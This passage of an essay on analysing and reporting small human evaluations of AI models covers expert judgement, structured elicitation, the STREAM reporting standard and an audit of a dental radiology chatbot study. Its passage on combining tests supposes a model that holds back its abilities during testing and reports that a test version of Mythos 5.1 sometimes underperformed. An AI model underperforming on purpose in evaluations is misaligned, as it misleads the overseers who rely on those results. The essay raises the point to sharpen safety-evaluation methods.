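The first point is right when the reasons can be checked. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its figures were guesses and that some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten. A second expert can confirm an error like that from the transcript. The error's value as evidence doesn't depend on how the developer chose the first expert, and asking ten more people about it would add little. This evidence doesn't come from sampling opinions, so a confidence interval can't capture it.

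A few observations are strongest as evidence when they show that something is possible. If one expert gets correct and dangerous help from a model, then the model can give such help, even if many other experts failed to get it. An error shows only that the model failed in that session. To conclude that the model cannot succeed, the developer needs a reason to think that it would still fail with better prompts, more attempts or a user who knows how to challenge its answers. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that users who knew how to do this caught more of the model's errors, which suggests that some failures depend on the user.

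A bare score of 2 out of 4 has none of these advantages. If a developer publishes only the scores, readers have to treat them as a small sample.

Combining tests provides less evidence of safety if they would fail for the same reason. Suppose three tests each have a 40% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 6% of the time. If half of each test's misses have a common cause, such as a test version of the model that holds back its abilities, all three miss it about 21% of the time.

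If someone initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, three clean results would lower that chance to 1.6% in the first case and 5% in the second, assuming that a safe model always passes. The concern is realistic, because Anthropic says that the version of Mythos 5.1 used in some tests occasionally refused or underperformed, though it doubts that this affected the conclusions. A developer that relies on combined evidence should therefore list the causes that could make several tests fail together.

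### Making expert judgement checkable

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting opinions in a form that others can examine. For a panel of three to 16 people, the following steps take little extra time:

1. Define the event so that people could later agree on whether it happened, including a date and the tools that the model may use.
2. Ask for a probability from 0% to 100% instead of a choice between words. METR suggests either this or an option for a chance below 1%.
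3. Use neutral wording, and record how much access each person had to the model and for how long.
4. Collect answers and reasons privately, before any discussion.
5. Let people discuss the reasons and revise their answers, then publish both rounds.
6. Put the same follow-up questions to everyone, including those whose answers suggest low risk.
7. Ask what result would change each person's mind, and test some of those results.

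Suppose 12 of 16 employees put the chance that a model could replace a junior researcher at 2%, and the other four put it at 40%. A survey whose lowest option is "below 50%" would record this as 0 of 16. The average probability is 11.5%, and the developer could use the split between the two groups to decide whom to question next. If the four who answered 40% have used the model for longer or in a different kind of work, their answer may deserve more weight than the majority's.

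The developer can also use the probabilities to check the experts. Before the main question, it can ask about tests whose results the organisers know but the panel doesn't, such as how often an earlier model completed a certain task. After the release, it can score the forecasts. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the model did replace a junior researcher within the three months, the employees who had said 2% would each score 0.96 and those who had said 40% would each score 0.36. One question cannot show who is a good forecaster, but a developer that releases several models a year could soon have dozens of scored answers from each regular panel member.

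## Reporting a small evaluation and checking a published one

A small evaluation needs an analysis that fits its design and the claim being made, and a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat that analysis. The table covers five common designs.

| Design | Recommended analysis | Reason | What it allows one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, fewer than six raters | Paired t-test on the raters' average gaps, planned in advance, with every gap printed | A two-sided signed-rank test cannot reach 0.05 with so few raters | Whether similar raters would, on average, favour one model on these prompts |
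| Several models, few raters | Paired t-tests for each pair, with Holm's correction | The Nemenyi test's verdict on two models depends on the other models | Which pairs differ, for similar raters on these prompts |
| Many prompts, few raters | Mixed-effects model with rater-by-model and prompt-by-model terms and Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom | Extra prompts do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few raters | How large the gap is for similar raters and similar prompts |
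| Few experts, yes-or-no judgement | The count with an exact or Wilson interval, and each expert's reasons | The normal approximation fails for small counts | What share of similar experts would say yes, but not whether they would be right |
| No harmful outputs | One-sided 95% upper bound | A count of zero does not mean a rate of zero | How high the rate of harm that raters can recognise could still be on similar prompts |

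Many studies fit more than one row. For models A and B in the original invented study, the first row gives a p-value of 0.013 and the third gives 0.08. Before seeing the scores, the developer should choose the row whose last column matches the claim.

The t-tests are of little use with only two raters. If their gaps were 0.2 and 0.4, the 95% interval would run from about −1.0 to 1.6. It is better to treat two raters as fixed, analyse the prompts as the sample and limit the claim to those two people.

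### What a reader needs to redo the analysis

Suppose the developer of model B published only the averages of the five raters' scores, 2.40 for A and 2.10 for B, and their standard deviations, 0.43 and 0.30. Readers could not tell that all five raters favoured B. They would have to analyse the scores as if two separate groups had given them, which gives a p-value of 0.24 instead of 0.013. Publishing each rater's average for both models would fix this, but fitting a mixed-effects model requires the individual ratings.

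A full report contains the following:

1. Every rating from before any discussion, in a table with one row per rating and columns for the rater, prompt, model and score. Codes can replace names.
2. How the researchers recruited the raters, what qualifies them, whether they have ties to the developer, and how many dropped out.
3. The instructions and rubric, the prompts and answers, and the exact model versions and settings.
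4. What the raters could see, the order in which they saw it, and whether they could guess which model wrote an answer.
5. The planned analysis with its date, and every departure from it, with the reason and whether it came before or after unblinding.
6. An estimate, a 95% interval and an exact p-value for each planned comparison, and a list of everything else the researchers tested.
7. The claim in one sentence that names the raters, prompts and model versions it covers.

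The study of chatbots' advice on bacterial vaginosis, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, handled the first item well. Its five gynaecologists locked their separate ratings before discussing them. The main analysis used the scores they agreed on, and a second analysis, using the median of the locked ratings, reached the same conclusions. The study also discloses that the gynaecologists were not blinded to which chatbot had written each answer, because the researchers could not reliably remove names and stylistic cues without changing the text.

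Blinding is harder still in uplift trials, since participants know whether they are using AI. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers with and without AI agents. The paper partly addresses the blinding problem by publishing detailed logs of their sessions, which readers can check for signs that people worked differently for reasons unrelated to the AI's help. Such records matter even more if, as Romero-Severson and colleagues argue, the main product of an uplift study should be a description of what participants did.

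Researchers can use STROBE, a checklist from medicine for reporting observational studies. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), a study of AI agents with no human participants, lists where it covers each STROBE item, including how the sample size was chosen. A study with five raters could do the same in a page or two.

If the ratings are published, people who reanalyse them will sometimes disagree with the original results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research from the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. If critics choose their method after seeing the ratings, their analysis is exploratory too. The same guidelines cite evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields with data-sharing and code-sharing rules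 contain non-trivial coding errors, a good reason to publish the code as well.

### What STREAM asks about people

AI developers usually describe their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological risks. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all.

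STREAM formally covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and excludes uplift trials and red-teaming. But people often grade the answers to benchmark questions, or answer the questions themselves to provide a human baseline, and STREAM has criteria for both.

| Subject | Needed for partial credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
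| Grading | Instructions, and whether grading was blinded | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Some statement of how well graders agreed | A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, or a reason why none is suitable |
| People in the baseline | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
| Baseline results | Summary scores | Uncertainty, and differences from the AI's test |
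| Baseline conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and time actually spent |

Other criteria require developers to label their measures of uncertainty, state which results would have changed their conclusion, and say whether they registered that interpretation in advance. If STREAM had applied to uplift trials, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 would probably have failed the criterion on uncertainty because its ± figures were undefined.

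STREAM's requests are sensible, but a report could meet them all without including the individual ratings a reader needs to redo the analysis. The minimum for agreement is also too weak. A report would earn partial credit for merely stating that agreement was strong, even if it inferred this from a test that could not show it, as the study of chatbots' answers about bone cancer did.

In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary advice on uplift trials, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. They suggest reporting how the researchers chose the task, what they meant by "novice", what training in AI use the participants had, whether the model's safeguards were on, how the researchers checked that participants followed the rules, and the study's statistical power.

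### Have model reports met the standard?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions would have been wrong. For any single benchmark, the Claude report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19.

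The Gemini report shows why human baselines matter. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show only where developers started. Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, also left out uplift trials and red-teaming. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for later reports, so whether developers have since complied remains an open question.

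The signs since then are mixed. Anthropic now states some of its doubts. In June 2026, it called its judgement about Mythos 5's biological risk much less clear than for earlier models, and it held its later judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". But *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later system card, criticises the tests for the most serious biological threshold for drifting towards "vibe checks" as models outgrow the formal tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that the implementation of misuse evaluations in general is often opaque. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which tracks the reporting of 101,843 results for 5,816 models, also finds systematic gaps, though mostly in benchmark reporting.

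Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the fullest recent account of a developer's human study. Each attack plan's score was based on four to six expert ratings, and the experts did not know whether the planner had used the model. Another expert was brought in when two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale. The paper also gives the experts' qualifications and the rule for declaring uplift.

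Even so, the main text gives no measure of agreement between the experts, and the group sizes in its results table add up to 531, not the stated 527. The discrepancy is probably harmless, but readers cannot resolve it without the data. The paper reports no "material uplift" in biology, which means only that the results did not meet a strict criterion. The criterion required a difference of at least 10% of the scale that was significant after a Bonferroni correction, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Upper confidence limits would show how much uplift the study could have missed.

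### What developers can release when the details are sensitive

Ratings can usually be released even when some prompts and answers must be withheld because they would help an attacker or because developers could train models on the test questions. A row recording that rater 2 gave item 17 a score of 4 reveals neither the prompt nor the answer. The codes should be random and the topic labels broad, because a list of high scores beside specific topics could show attackers where the model is most useful.

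Graders' privacy is harder to protect in a small panel. If a report describes three chemists' careers and prints their scores in the same order, colleagues could work out who gave the model a 0. Researchers can describe the panel as a group and print the scores under random codes. They should ask the graders to consent to this before the study. STREAM allows reports to leave out details that would identify individual graders.

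If a developer cannot release the ratings, a few summary figures are still useful to readers. In a crossed study such as the follow-up of A and B, readers can calculate the gap's standard error from its three variance components and the numbers of raters and prompts. They can also calculate what the standard error would have been with ten raters. These figures would not reveal a rare severe failure, so the developer should also report how many answers received a 4 or 5 from at least one rater.

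Another option is to show the details to an outsider. STREAM gives credit for sensitive information that a report omits if an independent third party has seen it and the report includes that party's statement. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives developers only summary statistics so that they cannot train for particular tasks. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own assessment beside the company's, and it corrects errors publicly. A useful statement from an outsider would confirm that they had the dated plan and all the ratings, reran the planned analysis and got the same interval. A statement that they "reviewed the evaluation" is of little use without those details.

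Developers also need to agree on which system a result applies to. A working group at NTI (2026), a security non-profit, treats the prompts, settings, tools and safeguards as part of the tested system, along with the model. A developer can usually describe these in general terms without revealing dangerous content.

### Auditing the dental radiology study

In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, Kapoor, Garg and colleagues compared how ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answered 20 questions that patients might ask about dental X-rays. They drew the questions from a pool of 57, with advice from seven radiologists who took no further part. Each chatbot answered each question once, in late April 2026. Three other radiologists, each with at least five years' experience, scored all 60 answers on several scales. Each chatbot therefore has 60 safety ratings,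 three for each of its 20 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is safer.

| Safety rating | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

#### The units and the test

Kapoor and colleagues average the three radiologists' scores for each answer and treat the 20 questions, not the 60 ratings per chatbot, as the independent units. After a Friedman test, they compare each pair of chatbots using an exact sign test with Holm's correction. ChatGPT scored higher than each rival on safety for every question, which gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.000006 for each of these comparisons. Their confidence interval implies that ChatGPT would score higher on at least 83% of similar questions.

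This is a sound choice of test for a claim about questions. They also considered an ordinal mixed-effects model, but it gave unstable or infinite estimates on several scales. On the safety scale, for example, every ChatGPT rating was a 5 and no other rating was, so the data put no upper limit on the odds ratio.

#### The near-constant ratings

Gemini and Copilot each received two 3s, and their average safety scores tied on every question, so their 3s must have fallen on the same question or questions. The published intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between raters, is 0.958. This is possible only if all four 3s fell on one question. If they had been split across two questions, the correlation would have been about 0.91. So on the other 19 questions, all three radiologists gave the same scores, 5 for ChatGPT and 4 for each of the others.

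Ratings this uniform make the results look more precise than they are. A t-test on the 20 questions would put ChatGPT's lead over Gemini at 1.03 points, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.10. The high agreement figure mostly reflects the gap between ChatGPT and the other two chatbots, so it provides little evidence about whether the radiologists could tell a safer Gemini answer from a less safe one.

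There is reason to think they did not. In a later review, Kapoor and colleagues found outdated or unqualified advice about lead aprons or thyroid collars in 12 of Gemini's answers, 11 of Copilot's and one of ChatGPT's. Current US guidance advises against routine shielding. Gemini's 12 flagged answers and its other eight received almost identical safety scores. One flagged answer suggested two lead aprons during pregnancy. Two radiologists marked it down for misinformation but still gave it a 4 for safety. ChatGPT's flagged answer got a 5 from everyone.

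The radiologists may have formed an overall opinion of each chatbot and applied it to every answer. The researchers removed the chatbots' names but kept the formatting, and did not test whether the radiologists recognised which chatbot wrote each answer. If each radiologist made one judgement per chatbot, the 20 questions are not independent, and the only independent units are the three radiologists. The exact p-value is then 0.11, as calculated earlier with raters as blocks.

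#### What the researchers concede

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including the ceiling effects, the unverified blinding, the possibility of such overall impressions and the mismatch between scores and content. They warn that their agreement figures do not show that the scores are valid. They also note that ChatGPT was a paid version with extra reasoning switched on, while the other two were free, so the study cannot show that one company's model is better than another's. They released the answers, the individual ratings and the coding key, which is more than many studies release.

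Their stated limits on the conclusions cover the answers, chatbot versions, questions and dates, but not the raters. That is an important omission, because another three radiologists might have used the scale differently. The strongest sentence that the safety ratings support is:

> Three radiologists rated the safety of chatbot answers to 20 general questions about dental X-rays. Each chatbot answered each question once, in April 2026. On every question, a paid version of ChatGPT with reasoning enabled received a higher average score than free versions of Gemini and Copilot.

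The review of shielding advice gives some separate support for ChatGPT's answers. A McNemar test comparing ChatGPT's one flagged answer with Gemini's 12 gives a p-value between 0.001 and 0.004, depending on whether Gemini's answer to the same question was also flagged. But the researchers defined the categories after the original scoring and did not review the answers blind, so this result is exploratory.

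Because the answers are public, another group could settle much of the doubt by standardising the formatting, shuffling the answers and asking new radiologists to list specific errors before giving a safety score. If the new radiologists scored Gemini's 12 flagged answers lower than its other eight, readers would have more reason to believe that the scale measures safety.
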